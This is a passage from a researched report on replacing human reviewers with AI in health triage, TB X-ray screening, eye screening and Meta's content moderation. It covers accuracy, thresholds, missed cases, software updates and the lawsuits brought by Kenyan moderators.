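Language and spelling reduce accuracy further. Noora Health's users write in seven languages, usually in the Roman alphabet, and often mix languages within a sentence. *Script Gap* (Jagga et al., 2025) tested LLMs on real Indian messages like these. Writing in Roman letters lowered a combined score for misses and false alarms by up to 24 points out of 100, even when the model had understood the message.

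Voice messages help people who can't type easily, but they introduce transcription errors. ASHABot's software once transcribed a question about a baby's slow breathing as one about a slow mother-in-law, because the Hindi words sound alike. The LLM inferred the intended question and answered it. Another time, the software transcribed BCG, a tuberculosis vaccine, as "BCC", and a nurse-midwife ignored the question because she had never heard of BCC. CataractBot answered "I don't know" to 27% of voice messages. LLM-written test questions are unlikely to contain mistakes like these.

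Finally, a rater can give full marks to "go to hospital now" whether or not the woman goes. In the CataractBot pilot, a relative asked if an operation could wait and the doctor replied, "Please come and check". The relative was annoyed, because the trip would take two or three hours. A pregnant woman may have to find transport at night and pay for it. Jacaranda Health's *Faith's Story* describes a better outcome, in which an emergency transport team collected a bleeding woman from her home. Accounts of the service differ on the help available to someone who falls ill at night. *Faith's Story* says that staff handled urgent cases by day while automation helped to cover the night, but the trial report describes a help desk staffed at all hours.

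### Who would know if a patient came to harm?

The studies of CataractBot, ASHABot and Noora Health's software report no patient injured by a wrong answer. But the researchers mainly analysed messages, ratings and interviews, and did not track patients' health. Noora Health plans a randomised trial that will measure outcomes, but its nurses read every message, so the trial won't show what happens without that review.

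One conversation in the ASHABot study shows how harm could stay hidden. In a crowded vaccination session, an ASHA gave two babies each other's vaccines. She asked the chatbot, which said she could give the missed vaccine the following month. She told the researchers that the answer relieved her and that without it she would have kept visiting the babies at home to check on them. The advice may have been sound, but those visits would have been the most likely way for anyone to discover a reaction, and her supervisor could not see the chat. The researchers had good reason to keep the chats private, because ASHAs were afraid to ask their supervisors basic questions.

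PROMPTS is better placed to find harm because Jacaranda has the women's phone numbers and its staff call some of them back. But they call women whose messages the software flagged and who then received treatment. If the software classed a woman's headache as routine, she gets no such call, and a hospital that later treats her for seizures may never learn about her text.

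## Can software decide alone who is sent for a test or to a specialist?

Software that reads chest X-rays for TB has a much narrower job than a health chatbot. It looks for signs of one disease in one kind of image, and a positive result leads only to another test. This makes it a good candidate for use without a qualified reviewer, if any medical software can safely be used that way.

A screening programme with no radiologist typically works like this:

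1. A technician takes a digital X-ray of the person's chest, often in a truck or a tent.
2. The CAD software gives the image a score, on a scale of 0 to 1 or 0 to 100. A higher score means that the image looks more like TB, but a score of 50 doesn't mean a 50% chance of having it.
3. If the score reaches the programme's threshold, the person coughs up a sputum sample.
4. A laboratory tests the sample, usually with Xpert, a molecular test that uses up one cartridge per sample. People who test positive start treatment.

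People who score below the threshold go home untested unless the programme has some other reason to test them, such as a long-lasting cough, so the laboratory never tests most of the missed cases.

Confirmatory testing also corrects false alarms imperfectly. *Clinical evaluation of computer-aided digital x-ray detection of pulmonary tuberculosis* (Scott, Perumal and colleagues, 2025) uses South African data to model the screening of 10,000 people, 100 of whom have TB. At a low threshold, the software flags 90 of the 100, along with 5,455 people who don't have TB. Xpert then clears 98% of those false alarms. But it wrongly diagnoses TB in the other 109 people and detects only 59 of the 90 true cases, so most of the people who start treatment in this model don't have the disease.

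A laboratory test can also wrongly overrule the software. *Beyond overall accuracy* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on this software, describes a study of people who lived with a TB patient. More than 30% of those with a high score and a negative first test turned out to have TB after more intensive testing or follow-up.

### What WHO based its recommendation on

Since 2021, WHO has recommended that CAD software "may be used in place of human readers" to interpret chest X-rays of people aged 15 and over. The recommendation is conditional, and WHO rated the certainty of the evidence as low. WHO kept the wording in a 2025 guideline on TB and other illnesses.

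The experts who advised WHO looked at three programs: CAD4TB, qXR and Lunit INSIGHT CXR. They considered two uses separately, screening people who have not sought care and triaging patients who come to a clinic. The table gives the ranges across the studies they used.

| Use | Reader | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening | Software | 90–92% | 23–66% |
| Screening | Human | 82–93% | 14–63% |
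| Triage | Software | 90–91% | 25–79% |
| Triage | Human | 89–96% | 36–63% |

The software's sensitivity looks steady because the evaluators set each product's threshold so that it found 90% of the TB cases, and then measured its specificity. A real TB programme has to choose its threshold before it knows who has TB, and WHO acknowledges that the same software at the same threshold performed quite differently from place to place.

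The specificity figures are more informative, and they are not very good. In the screening studies, neither the software nor the human readers met WHO's minimum target for a screening test, which was 90% sensitivity with 70% specificity. At its lowest specificity, the software flagged 77 of every 100 people who didn't have TB.

Because the two sets of ranges overlap so much, WHO's experts concluded that software and human readers differ little. They also argued that in many clinics, general practitioners with no training in radiology read the X-rays, and they are probably worse at it than the readers in the studies.

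Later comparisons of the software with human readers have had mixed results. In Scott and colleagues' data, the software was slightly better than expert readers who flagged any abnormality, with a specificity of 54% against their 50% when both found about 85% of cases. *CAD4TB software updates* (Fehr, Gunda and colleagues, 2023) found that a radiologist did better in a rural South African district, with a specificity of 67% against 57% to 63% for three versions of the software at about the same sensitivity.

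In June 2025, WHO approved six software products for TB screening that manufacturers had submitted for independent testing, according to the WHO announcement reproduced in EATG's *WHO approves six software products for the computer-aided detection of TB* (2025). WHO still did not recommend the software for children under 15, and it repeated that anyone who screens positive needs a confirming test before treatment.

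### Seven programs in seven countries

The choice of product can matter as much as the choice between software and a person. Worodria, Castro and colleagues (2026), in *A multi-country head-to-head accuracy comparison*, ran seven programs on X-rays from 3,901 adults in India, Madagascar, the Philippines, South Africa, Tanzania, Uganda and Vietnam. All had come to a clinic after coughing for at least two weeks.

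When the researchers set each program to find 90% of TB cases, specificity ranged from 30.9% for the worst to 73.5% for the best, CAD4TB. Two others, qXR and INSIGHT CXR, also reached WHO's target of 70%. Suppose a clinic sees 1,000 such patients, 150 with TB. Either program would find 135 of the 150, but the clinic would need about 360 laboratory tests with the best program and about 720 with the worst.

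This is good news for clinics that see people with a cough, but it is less informative about screening in markets and villages. Scott and colleagues cite an estimate that more than half of people with confirmed TB have no symptoms. Their disease is often at an earlier stage and harder to see on an X-ray. *Whom tuberculosis tests detect and why it matters* (2026) warns that fixed accuracy targets can hide how much results depend on the people tested and on the other tests in the pathway. In Scott and colleagues' study of community screening, CAD4TB could find 90% of cases only at a threshold where it also flagged 55% of people without TB (a specificity of 45%).

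### Two thresholds in Manila

The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) runs TB screening in Tondo, a very crowded district of Manila, from a truck with an X-ray machine. *Computer-aided detection pragmatic threshold calibration in TB active case finding* (Carnimeo, Phillips and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team chose a threshold for CAD4TB.

Before the software arrived, radiologists on site sent about 35% of people for a sputum test. The truck could screen up to 87 people a day and the laboratory could take 30 samples, which also comes to about 35%. The team ran the software on 641 old X-rays and found that a threshold of 27 would flag the same share. They started at 25 to catch more cases. Two weeks later the software was flagging 37.5% of people, more than the laboratory could handle, so they raised the threshold to 28, and eight months after that to 32.

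The table shows how different thresholds would have affected people who scored 28 or more. The number of cases found at a threshold of 50 is calculated from the number lost by raising the threshold from 40 to 50.

| Threshold | Sputum tests | Cases found | Cases missed, compared with a threshold of 28 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | 2,218 | 340 | – |
| 32 | 1,816 | 333 | 7 |
| 40 | 1,255 | 314 | 26 |
| 50 | 854 | 291 | 49 |
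| 60 | 639 | 252 | 88 |

Raising the threshold from 28 to 32 saved 402 tests and missed seven people, or one person for every 57 tests saved. That seems a reasonable trade for a laboratory at its limit. Raising it further would have missed more people for each test saved. Going from 32 to 60 would have saved another 1,177 tests but missed 81 more people, or one for every 15 tests saved. The last part of that increase, from 50 to 60, would have saved fewer than six tests for each person missed.

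According to Carnimeo and colleagues, the manufacturer recommended a threshold of 60. That threshold would have missed 26% of the cases. (The paper's discussion gives 15.5%, but that covers only the cases missed by raising the threshold from 50 to 60.) A programme that installed the software and left the settings alone would have had no way of noticing the missed cases, because its laboratory would have reported a high share of positive samples and no backlog.

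These figures count only the cases that somebody tested for, so they leave out most people with TB who scored below 28. After the threshold rose to 32, the share of people screened who turned out to have TB fell from 4.9% to 4.2%. The figures don't explain this fall, because seven missed cases out of 340 would lower the share by only about 0.1 percentage points. The truck moves between neighbourhoods, so it may have reached healthier people that summer, or the difference could be chance. However, the records would look the same if more cases had been missed.

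The software in Manila did not really decide alone, either. Anyone with symptoms such as a cough of two weeks or more had a sputum test whatever their score. A radiologist could also overrule the software, and one staff member told the researchers that the team was lucky to have a radiologist. Another was relaxed about missed cases, reasoning that a person with TB would keep having symptoms and come back. That may be true of patients who already cough, but it is less reassuring for people without symptoms, particularly in a district where many people come for temporary work at the port and soon leave.

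### When the budget sets the threshold

MSF responded to its laboratory's limits partly by buying an Xpert machine and hiring a technician, and later bought another machine and hired another technician. A programme without the money for this has to raise the threshold until it has no more samples than cartridges.

The Manila figures give a rough idea of how many cases would be missed. If the laboratory could take only 17 samples a day instead of 30, the threshold would have to rise from 28 to about 40, and the programme would miss 26 of the 340 cases. With nine samples a day, the threshold would have to rise to about 60, and the programme would miss 88. Those 88 people with TB would be told that their X-rays were clear, and they would go untreated without anyone having decided that they should. A manager would only have changed one number in the settings because the cartridges had run short.

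The usual way of measuring efficiency makes this worse. Scott and colleagues estimated the cost of each case found and treated when a programme screens 10,000 people, 100 of whom have TB:

| Who gets an Xpert test | Tests | Cases found | Cases missed | Cost per case found and treated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 10,000 | 65 | 35 | US$4,698 |
| People who score 5 or more | 5,545 | 59 | 41 | US$3,745 |
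| People who score 24 or more | 2,987 | 50 | 50 | US$2,940 |
| People who score 50 or more | 1,082 | 40 | 60 | US$2,207 |

A manager whose donor judges her on cost per case would choose a threshold of 50, which misses the most people. The cost of finding each extra case is a more useful measure. Lowering the threshold from 50 to 5 finds 19 more people and adds about US$131,000 to the total cost, or roughly US$6,900 for each extra person found. Whether that is worth spending depends heavily on how many others those 19 people would infect, which the model does not include.

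A sensible threshold may miss few infectious people, which makes its misses a little less worrying. In part of their data, Scott and colleagues identified 44 people who were probably infectious. The software flagged all of them at a threshold of 5 and 41 of them at a threshold of 10. But the researchers judged infectiousness partly by whether the X-ray showed a cavity in the lung, so the group included people whose disease was easy for the software to detect.

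Cheaper testing would reduce the pressure to set a high threshold. WHO's *Near point-of-care tests, tongue swabs, and sputum pooling for TB* recommends simpler samples and pooling sputum to save money. A laboratory mixes samples from several people, tests the mixture once, and tests each person separately only if the mixture is positive.

Pooling samples would suit people with middling scores, because few of them have TB. The 402 tests that Manila saved by raising its cutoff from 28 to 32 would have found seven people with TB. Testing those samples in pools of four would take about 101 tests, plus at most 28 retests to identify the seven. That is about 129 cartridges instead of 402, or 18 for each person found instead of 57. Mixing dilutes each sample, so the laboratory might miss one or two of the seven, but this still seems much better than testing none of the samples.

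### Choosing a threshold for one place

In South Africa, CAD4TB version 7 needed a threshold of 5 to find 90% of cases. Scott and colleagues cite a survey in neighbouring Lesotho where it needed a threshold of 9. They give the developer's recommended threshold as 50, while the Manila team gives 60 for the same version. WHO says each programme should calibrate the software locally, by working out from its own patients which threshold gives acceptable results.

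Calibrating the software properly is expensive. *Computer-aided interpretation of chest radiography reveals the spectrum of tuberculosis* recommends a pilot in which everyone gives sputum whatever their score, because otherwise nobody finds out which people with low scores have TB. Under the assumptions in WHO's calibration toolkit, Scott and colleagues needed at least 138 people with TB and 138 without. Where 1% of people have TB, a programme would have to test about 13,800 people to find 138 with the disease. Few programmes that use software because they are short of money could afford that much testing.

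The Manila team wanted a cheaper method, so it set the software to flag the same share of people as its radiologists had. Any programme with past X-rays and referrals could copy this. However, software and a radiologist can each flag 35% of people without flagging the same ones. A place that never had a radiologist, like the refugee camps in Chad, also has no referral rate to match. It could still start by referring the largest share of people its laboratory can test, count how many test positive in each band of scores, and raise the threshold only if almost nobody in the lowest band tests positive. The Manila team did roughly this in its second step.

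### The people nobody tested in Uganda

*Performance of universal and stratified computer-aided detection thresholds* (Sung, Kitonsa and colleagues, 2025), the largest recent study of thresholds, shows how much depends on people with very low scores. The researchers screened 52,835 people around Kampala, in tents near clinics, markets and transport hubs. The software, qXR, scores images from 0 to 1. For most of the study, the researchers asked everyone who scored 0.1 or more for sputum.

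The laboratory found TB in 382 people. Another 43,886 people had scored below 0.1, and none of them had a test on the basis of the X-ray. To estimate sensitivity, the researchers had to assume how many of them had TB:

- If the figure was 0.1%, about 44 people went home with TB. The software's sensitivity at a threshold of 0.1 was then about 90%.
- If it was 0.3%, the estimated rate for Uganda as a whole, about 132 people went home with TB, and the sensitivity was about 75%.

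A difference of two people in a thousand determines whether a program meets WHO's sensitivity target or falls well short. The researchers consider 0.1% more likely, and another Ugandan study that tested everyone gives some support for this. People with nearly normal X-rays should also have less TB than the population as a whole. But a program that has never tested people with low scores can't assume that the 90% applies to it.

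Under the researchers' preferred assumption, the manufacturer's threshold of 0.5 had a sensitivity of 79% and a specificity of 95%. Lowering it to 0.1 raised sensitivity to 90%, but cut specificity to 84% and meant asking about three times as many people for sputum.

Sung and colleagues then tried giving different groups different thresholds. Men in the study were about four times as likely as women to have TB, while older people often had abnormal X-rays for other reasons. The same score therefore means different things for different people. The researchers looked for the score at which 2% of a group would test positive:

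| Group | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Men aged 15–39 | 0.47 |
| Men aged 40 and over | 0.53 |
| Women aged 15–39 | 0.52 |
| Women aged 40 and over | 0.89 |

These thresholds found 76.9% of cases, compared with 75.0% for a single threshold that produced the same share of false alarms. Finding about two more cases in every hundred is worth having, but the gain only just reached statistical significance, and a similar gain at lower thresholds did not. The rule would also be awkward to apply, because someone would have to explain to a 45-year-old woman with a score of 0.8 why she was sent home without a test while a young man with a score of 0.5 was asked for a sample.

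### Whom the software serves badly

The software is less reliable for people with HIV, who are among those who most need a correct answer. Advanced HIV can make TB look less typical on an X-ray. In a Zambian study that Chen and colleagues describe, the software found 90% of TB cases among people without HIV but 82% among those with it, and it also raised more false alarms for people with HIV.

Software can wrongly flag people who have had TB before, because old scars can look like active disease. In one South African comparison, qXR at a threshold of 0.5 correctly cleared 87% of people without active TB who had never had the disease, but only 37% of those who had. Raising the threshold for former patients would spare many of them a test but miss some whose disease had come back. Worodria and colleagues found that separate thresholds helped most groups but did not solve the problem for people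 with HIV, people with earlier TB or people aged 50 and over.

A radiologist can take a patient's history into account, but according to *Early user perspectives on using computer-aided detection software*, a 2023 paper, programs at that time did not use age or medical history to calculate a score. A health worker can partly make up for this without a radiologist by asking people whether they have HIV or have had TB, and sending those at high risk for a test whatever the software finds. Chen and colleagues insist that, for people with HIV, a low score should never delay a test they would otherwise have had.

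A radiologist may also miss the TB that software misses. In the rural district that Fehr and colleagues studied, an expert reader judged the lungs normal in 19 of 99 people with confirmed TB. Some TB does not show up on an X-ray, and finding it requires testing more sputum, whether software or a radiologist reads the images.

A plainer gap is that WHO's recommendation does not cover anyone under 15, although Scott and colleagues attribute 5–10% of the world's TB burden to children and young adolescents. At a site with software but no radiologist, a nine-year-old with a cough can have an X-ray that nobody there is qualified to read.

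WHO's experts noted that the software they assessed could not detect lung diseases other than TB. A radiologist looking for TB may also notice a tumour or an enlarged heart. If only software reads the image, a man with early lung cancer might get a low score and go home, or get a high score, have a negative sputum test, and receive no further follow-up from the programme. Some newer products can also report other abnormalities, but that helps only if there is somewhere to send the patient, and each additional finding needs its own confirming test.

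### When an update changes what a score means

A software update can make a programme's carefully calibrated threshold unsuitable. Fehr and colleagues ran three successive versions of CAD4TB on the same 9,912 X-rays. Overall, the versions were about equally good at telling people with TB from people without it, but they distributed their scores differently.

| CAD4TB version | People sent for a test at a threshold of 40 | Confirmed cases missed at 40 | Threshold that matches the radiologist's sensitivity |
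|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 27.0% | 20 of 99 | 40 |
| 6 | 45.9% | 11 of 99 | 47 |
| 7 | 10.3% | 33 of 99 | 20 |

Suppose a programme uses version 6 of CAD4TB with a threshold of 40, then installs version 7 and keeps the same threshold. The number of tests falls by more than three quarters, and the number of missed cases triples. The manager sees lower costs and a higher share of positive samples, and could easily conclude that the new version is better. *Performance of CAD4TB artificial intelligence technology in TB screening programmes*, which used data from South Africa and Lesotho, also found that versions 6 and 7 need very different thresholds.

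Updates can also raise scores. *Comparison of different Lunit INSIGHT CXR software versions* found that a newer version was better at detecting TB, mainly among older men who had previously had the disease, but gave higher scores overall. Chen and colleagues report that keeping the old threshold would have cut specificity from 46% to 23%. Staff would notice that change much sooner than the one in CAD4TB, because the laboratory would fill up with samples.

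Fehr and colleagues complain that developers treat the differences between versions as trade secrets, and they want regulators to require disclosure. Meanwhile, a programme can partly protect itself by refusing automatic updates, keeping a few thousand old X-rays with their laboratory results, and running each new version on them before using it on patients. Fehr and colleagues were unsure whether this check would be enough or whether each update needs a new pilot. The check would at least have revealed a fall in referrals from 46% to 10%.

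### Eye screening and the journey to a specialist

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels at the back of the eye and cause blindness, though early treatment usually prevents it. A nurse photographs the eye, and software decides whether the patient should see an eye specialist. No cheap laboratory test comes between the software's decision and the specialist visit, so a false alarm can make a patient travel for a day unnecessarily.

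In one of the best-known field studies, Google tried its software in 11 Thai clinics in 2018 and 2019. The software had performed very well on good photographs, but Emma Beede and her colleagues at the company reported that it rejected 21% of the first 1,838 images from the clinics as too poor to grade, often because the nurses had no properly dark room to take them in. Rejecting a blurred image was safer than using it to clear a patient. But the rules sent patients whose images were rejected to a specialist, and some nurses thought these trips were unnecessary.

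A later Thai study, led by Paisan Ruamviboonsuk and published in 2022, was more encouraging. The software found 91% of patients with sight-threatening disease, compared with 85% for the retina specialists who checked the images, and the two had about the same specificity.

How quickly a result arrives can matter as much as its accuracy. In a Rwandan trial published the same year, Wanjiku Mathenge and colleagues studied 275 people who needed a referral. Half received the software's result on the spot, and the others waited several days for a human grader's. Of those who got their result immediately, 51.5% went to the specialist, compared with 39.6% of those who waited. The trial was small, and the difference was only just statistically significant.

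If it holds, though, software that misses more patients than a human grader could still get as many to a specialist, provided it gives results immediately. A grader who finds 90 of 100 patients but whose results arrive late would get about 36 of them to a specialist, and software with immediate results would need to find only 69 to match that. Adding a reviewer who delays the result could therefore leave more people untreated, even if she makes it more accurate. Under either arrangement, about half or more of the people who needed a specialist never saw one.

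Software can also free specialists' time. Michael Abràmoff and colleagues reported in 2023 on a trial at a Bangladeshi eye clinic, where patients whom the software cleared could leave without seeing the specialist. On days with the software, each specialist completed 1.59 patient visits an hour instead of 1.14. Although Abràmoff founded the company that makes the software, and the trial measured productivity rather than patients' sight, a gain of about 40% is large for a clinic with a long queue.

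### The conditions for deciding alone

The case for letting software decide alone is strongest when the software has one narrow task and a later test catches most of its false alarms before they do much harm. The programme has to set the threshold using data from local patients and check it again after every update. People also need another way to get tested after the software gives a negative result, as people with symptoms had in Manila. Without that route, people whose disease the software misses go untested until they become ill enough to seek help.

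The TB studies judge the software by cases found, tests used and money spent. The review *Artificial Intelligence for Tuberculosis Screening and Detection* (2026) finds that evidence on survival, lasting cure and quality of life remains limited. A health ministry with no radiologists could still reasonably decide to use the software, since finding three quarters of the cases in a district is far better than finding hardly any. It should budget for the sputum tests before choosing the threshold.

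Telephone triage is a harder case. The software has only the caller's description of symptoms, which could fit dozens of illnesses, and no single test can confirm or correct its answer. A programme can check a new version of TB software by running it on last year's X-rays and comparing the results with the laboratory's, but a telephone service that told a man with chest pain to rest at home usually has no record of what was wrong with him.

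## What happened when social media platforms replaced moderators with AI?

Some social media companies have cut many of their human reviewers, so AI moderation should be compared with the work those people did. Most of the recent evidence concerns Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, which spent much of 2026 handing its reviewing to LLMs. Meta's human reviewing was flawed. Much of it was low-cost and rushed, and the work made some reviewers ill.

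### How a platform judges a post

The usual process has four steps:

1. A classifier, a program that has learned from posts people have already labelled, scores each new post for how likely it is to break a rule, such as a ban on hate speech.
2. If the score is very high, the software removes the post. If it is low, the post stays up. Posts in between join a queue, along with many that users have reported.
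3. A moderator, who usually works for a contractor, opens each queued post and decides whether it breaks the rule.
4. A user whose post disappears may be able to appeal.

Moderators see only the posts in their queue, so if the classifier gives a death threat a low score, no moderator sees it unless somebody reports it. Reports became more important in January 2025. According to Platformer's *Meta surrenders to the right on speech*, Meta then limited its automated searches to serious violations, such as terrorism and drugs, and decided to review milder ones only after a user had reported them.

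An LLM can take over the moderator's step. It receives the post and the written rule and returns a decision. Older classifiers struggle with satire and changing slang, and LLMs are supposed to handle both better.

### Harmful posts left up, lawful posts taken down

In October 2021, during the war in Ethiopia's Tigray region, Facebook posts identified a chemistry professor, Meareg Amare, as Tigrayan and accused him of links to the Tigray People's Liberation Front. Commenters called him a snake and urged others to act quickly. Three weeks after the first post, a group of men followed him home from his university and shot him dead.

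*Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia* (Gathimba, 2026) describes the lawsuit that followed. The professor's son is suing Meta, and his co-plaintiffs are Fisseha Tekle, an Amnesty International legal adviser whom other posts had falsely called an agent of the Front, and the Katiba Institute, a Kenyan rights group. They allege that Facebook's algorithms spread hateful posts and that the company removed them too slowly or not at all. The case has not yet gone to trial.

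Facebook had human reviewers in Nairobi during the war, so employing people was not enough. Gathimba also blames the company's policy, writing that Facebook preferred "soft actions" to removing hateful posts because removals could hurt its measures of user engagement. Neither human nor AI reviewers can make up for a policy of leaving dangerous posts up.

The opposite error is to remove a lawful post. Meta designated the Kikuyu word "tugeges" as a slur and defined it as "retarded Kikuyu". *TLJTs Response to Meta Oversight Board* (2025), a public comment from The Legal Journal on Technology to the board Meta funds to review its decisions, calls this definition an extreme misinterpretation. It adds that Kenya's National Cohesion and Integration Commission sees the word more as a political label for blind followers.

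If the commission is right, Meta's rule was likely to catch ordinary political argument. Software that followed the list perfectly would repeat the mistake every time the word came up, and a test that judged the software against the same list would count each removal as correct. A moderator who spoke Kikuyu might notice the problem, but she might not have the authority to override the list.

A user whose post disappears usually finds out and can complain. Someone a post threatens may never see it, because it circulates among people who hate him. Managers are therefore likely to hear more about wrongful removals than missed threats. But a post that stays up is public, so outsiders can look for it, which they can't do with a patient whom triage software wrongly clears. openDemocracy's *Facebook lawsuit in Kenya could affect Big Tech accountability across Africa* describes how Global Witness,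 a human rights group, showed that Facebook had failed to detect hate-speech advertisements before Kenya's August 2022 election.

### The moderators in Nairobi

Meta hired Sama, an outsourcing company, to set up its first content review centre in sub-Saharan Africa. TIME's *Meta accused of human trafficking and union busting in Kenya* reports that staff there described widespread trauma and pay as low as US$1.50 an hour. Some told the Associated Press that they earned 60,000 Kenyan shillings (US$414) a month and had to watch horrific content for eight hours a day, according to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Kenya appellate court rules that Meta can be sued in Kenya*.

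With 22 working days a month, US$414 comes to about US$2.35 an hour. A moderator who spent one minute on each post would have cost between 2.5 and 4 cents per decision, roughly what the language model in the Kenyan clinics cost per patient. That is very little for a decision about a possible death threat, but the total is large for a company with billions of posts.

Moderators who spoke to Coda Story in Nairobi in 2023 said the work had left them with post-traumatic stress disorder, depression, insomnia and thoughts of suicide. An estimated 100,000 people worldwide work for contractors like Sama. The harm these moderators describe is a serious argument for automation, since nobody has to watch a killing that software can recognise. It is also a reason to doubt the quality of human decisions, because moderators who are exhausted and afraid of losing their jobs are probably worse at judging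 ambiguous content such as jokes.

Sama fired the moderator Daniel Motaung in 2019 after he led more than 100 colleagues in trying to form a union. He sued Sama and Meta in May 2022. In January 2023 Meta decided to close the Nairobi centre, and more than 200 people lost their jobs, according to Nothias's *Jurisdiction over Meta Inc. in Kenyan Courts*. The closure particularly affected people who handled languages such as Hausa and Zulu, according to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Inside the hidden battles of Africa’s gig workers*. Meta moved the work to another contractor, Majorel. The dismissed moderators also sued, and they allege that Meta told Majorel not to hire them.

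| Who is suing | Filed | Main complaint | Latest reported step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Motaung | May 2022 | Working conditions, human trafficking, union busting | April 2026: the court refused to dismiss his amended petition |
| A larger group of former moderators | March 2023 | Unfair dismissal, discriminatory hiring | April 2026: the court ordered witnesses for Meta and Sama to face cross-examination |
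| The professor's son, Fisseha Tekle and the Katiba Institute | December 2022 | Hateful posts in Ethiopia | November 2026: a hearing on whether they may add new evidence |

Meta spent years arguing that Kenyan courts had no power over it because it has no registered company there and did not employ the moderators. A labour judge disagreed and called Meta the "true employer", partly because the moderators worked in Facebook's own software. In June 2023 the court also ordered Facebook to provide them with medical and psychological care. Settlement talks failed later that year. Meta lost its appeal in September 2024, as ABC News' *Facebook loses jurisdiction appeal in Kenyan court* reported.

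The moderators' cases have moved slowly since then. The judge was due to rule on their petitions on 12 February 2026 but postponed the ruling, according to Capital FM (2026). On 22 April, almost four years after Motaung sued, the court ordered a Meta director to answer questions about her sworn statement that Meta had no part in hiring or dismissing moderators. By then the court had joined the two employment cases, which covered 187 former moderators, but had not set a date for the main hearing, according to Capital Business' *FB-owner faces Court setback as Kenyan Judge summons executives* (2026).

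The dispute has also become political. *Inside Kenya's Hidden Deals with Big Tech* (Atieno, Chukunzira and Saba, 2026) found that Sama took its legal problem to Kenya's president. Another 30 former moderators are seeking 3.6 billion shillings, according to *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims* (Muthoni). *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health* (Ngugi, 2026) reported that The Oversight Lab, an African human rights organisation, called for compensation and tighter regulation of outsourcing in November 2026. The organisation argued that workers now have to pursue a contractor instead of the company that benefits.

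Replacing moderators with software would spare others the same harm, but it does not help moderators who are already ill. It may also weaken their position, since a company has less reason to settle with workers it no longer needs.

### How Meta handed the work to AI

Meta's contractors had begun cutting jobs before the company announced its new systems. In 2025 the Canadian firm Telus International laid off 2,062 content moderators for Meta in Barcelona, saying its contract had ended. A union is asking a Spanish court to cancel the layoffs, according to The Straits Times' *Meta in Spanish lawsuit over mass content moderator layoffs* (2026). The end of the contract doesn't prove that software took over the work, because Meta could have moved it to another contractor, as it did in Nairobi.

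On 19 March 2026 Meta (2026) announced that it would use more advanced AI for content enforcement "over the next few years" and rely less on outside vendors. The vendors included the consulting company Accenture, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). People would still write the rules, evaluate the AI and make the most serious decisions, such as those on appeals by users whose accounts Meta had disabled. Meta promised in *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) to give AI the leading role only where it had consistently beaten the existing systems in every test.

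Less than a month later, Sama announced that it would lay off 1,108 people in Nairobi because Meta had ended a major contract. The layoffs don't prove that AI had replaced African moderators, because accounts differ on whether these workers moderated posts or labelled data for training AI. Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026) mentions only a discontinued programme. Meta had told the High Court that Sama stopped reviewing content in March 2023, so labelling seems more likely.

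Meta also cut its own staff. Reuters reported in March that the company planned to cut 20% or more of its workforce, according to *Meta says AI rollout will reduce reliance on external vendors*, by the Irish broadcaster RTÉ. In May Meta announced 8,000 job cuts, about a tenth of its workforce, including people on the integrity teams that deal with hate speech, disinformation and similar problems. APC, a network of digital rights groups, warns in *Meta’s AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia* that such cuts will hurt people in the region most, because moderation failures there have turned online abuse into persecution offline. It acknowledges that the earlier teams were chronically understaffed and inconsistent.

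In June the Financial Times reported that LLMs had already replaced about half of human review requests at Meta. Accounts of that report differ in important details. Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*, gives the target as 90% of review tasks by the end of 2026, although the headline refers to 90% of staff. According to heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*, the 90% applies only to certain types of content. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* includes the same limit but dates the first half of the change to 2025.

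Neither account lists the types of content the 90% covers. If it covers spam and fake shops but not hate speech, the change is much less worrying for someone in Ethiopia.

The Financial Times also reported that automation was expected to save Meta billions of dollars a year. Meta denied that it was automating to cut costs and cited quality instead. Employees complained that the models removed or hid harmless posts and that Meta didn't measure the models' performance well enough, which the company also disputed.

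The complaints were stronger by November. *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (bdnews24.com, 2026) reports that employees told The Guardian that cuts of a half or two-thirds had reduced some groups to "skeleton teams". They said the AI missed nuance, especially outside English, and quickly removed legitimate posts. One employee had tried to reach colleagues about a problem and found that their whole teams no longer existed. *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) recounts another employee saying that users had more trouble getting mistakes fixed, even if they knew someone at the company.

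These views come from a few anonymous insiders, some of whom may fear for their own jobs, and they include no error rates. But people who work on the system are among the few who can see its mistakes before users do. If it takes knowledge of Sri Lankan politics to see that a Sinhala post was wrongly removed, and the team with that knowledge is gone, the post is likely to stay down.

Meta replied that in its latest tests, the newer systems made 13% fewer mistakes than humans, on average, and found 10% more violations. It had given the same two figures in June, so they aren't evidence against complaints about what happened between June and November.

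### What Meta's tests measured

Meta published impressive results in March. One system stopped 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught. Another found twice as much adult sexual solicitation as the human teams did, with over 60% fewer mistakes. A third cut user reports of impersonation by more than 80% for the most impersonated celebrities.

These tasks may also be among the easiest to automate in every language. Meta says its AI spotted a fake sporting goods store from a real logo, unusually low prices and a suspicious web address. None of those clues requires much knowledge of the local language. But whether "snake" refers to an animal, a dishonest politician or an ethnic group depends on the language and on recent events. A system could therefore be excellent at finding fake shops but poor at recognising incitement in Amharic.

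Meta tests each system by comparing its decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers. This is sensible if the reviewers know the language and the place, but if they don't, they and the AI may agree on a wrong answer, which the test will count as a success. The models also learned from earlier human decisions, according to The Decoder. They may therefore have copied the habits of moderators who were tired or following a bad definition.

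According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), which covers late 2025, the company wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the hundreds of billions of pieces of content posted on Facebook and Instagram in a quarter. This is a share of everything people posted, most of which was never in danger of removal, and not a share of what Meta removed. If people posted 200 billion pieces, 0.1% would be 200 million wrongful removals. If Meta removed 400 million pieces in all, nearly half of those removals could have been wrong and the reported figure would still be below 0.1%.

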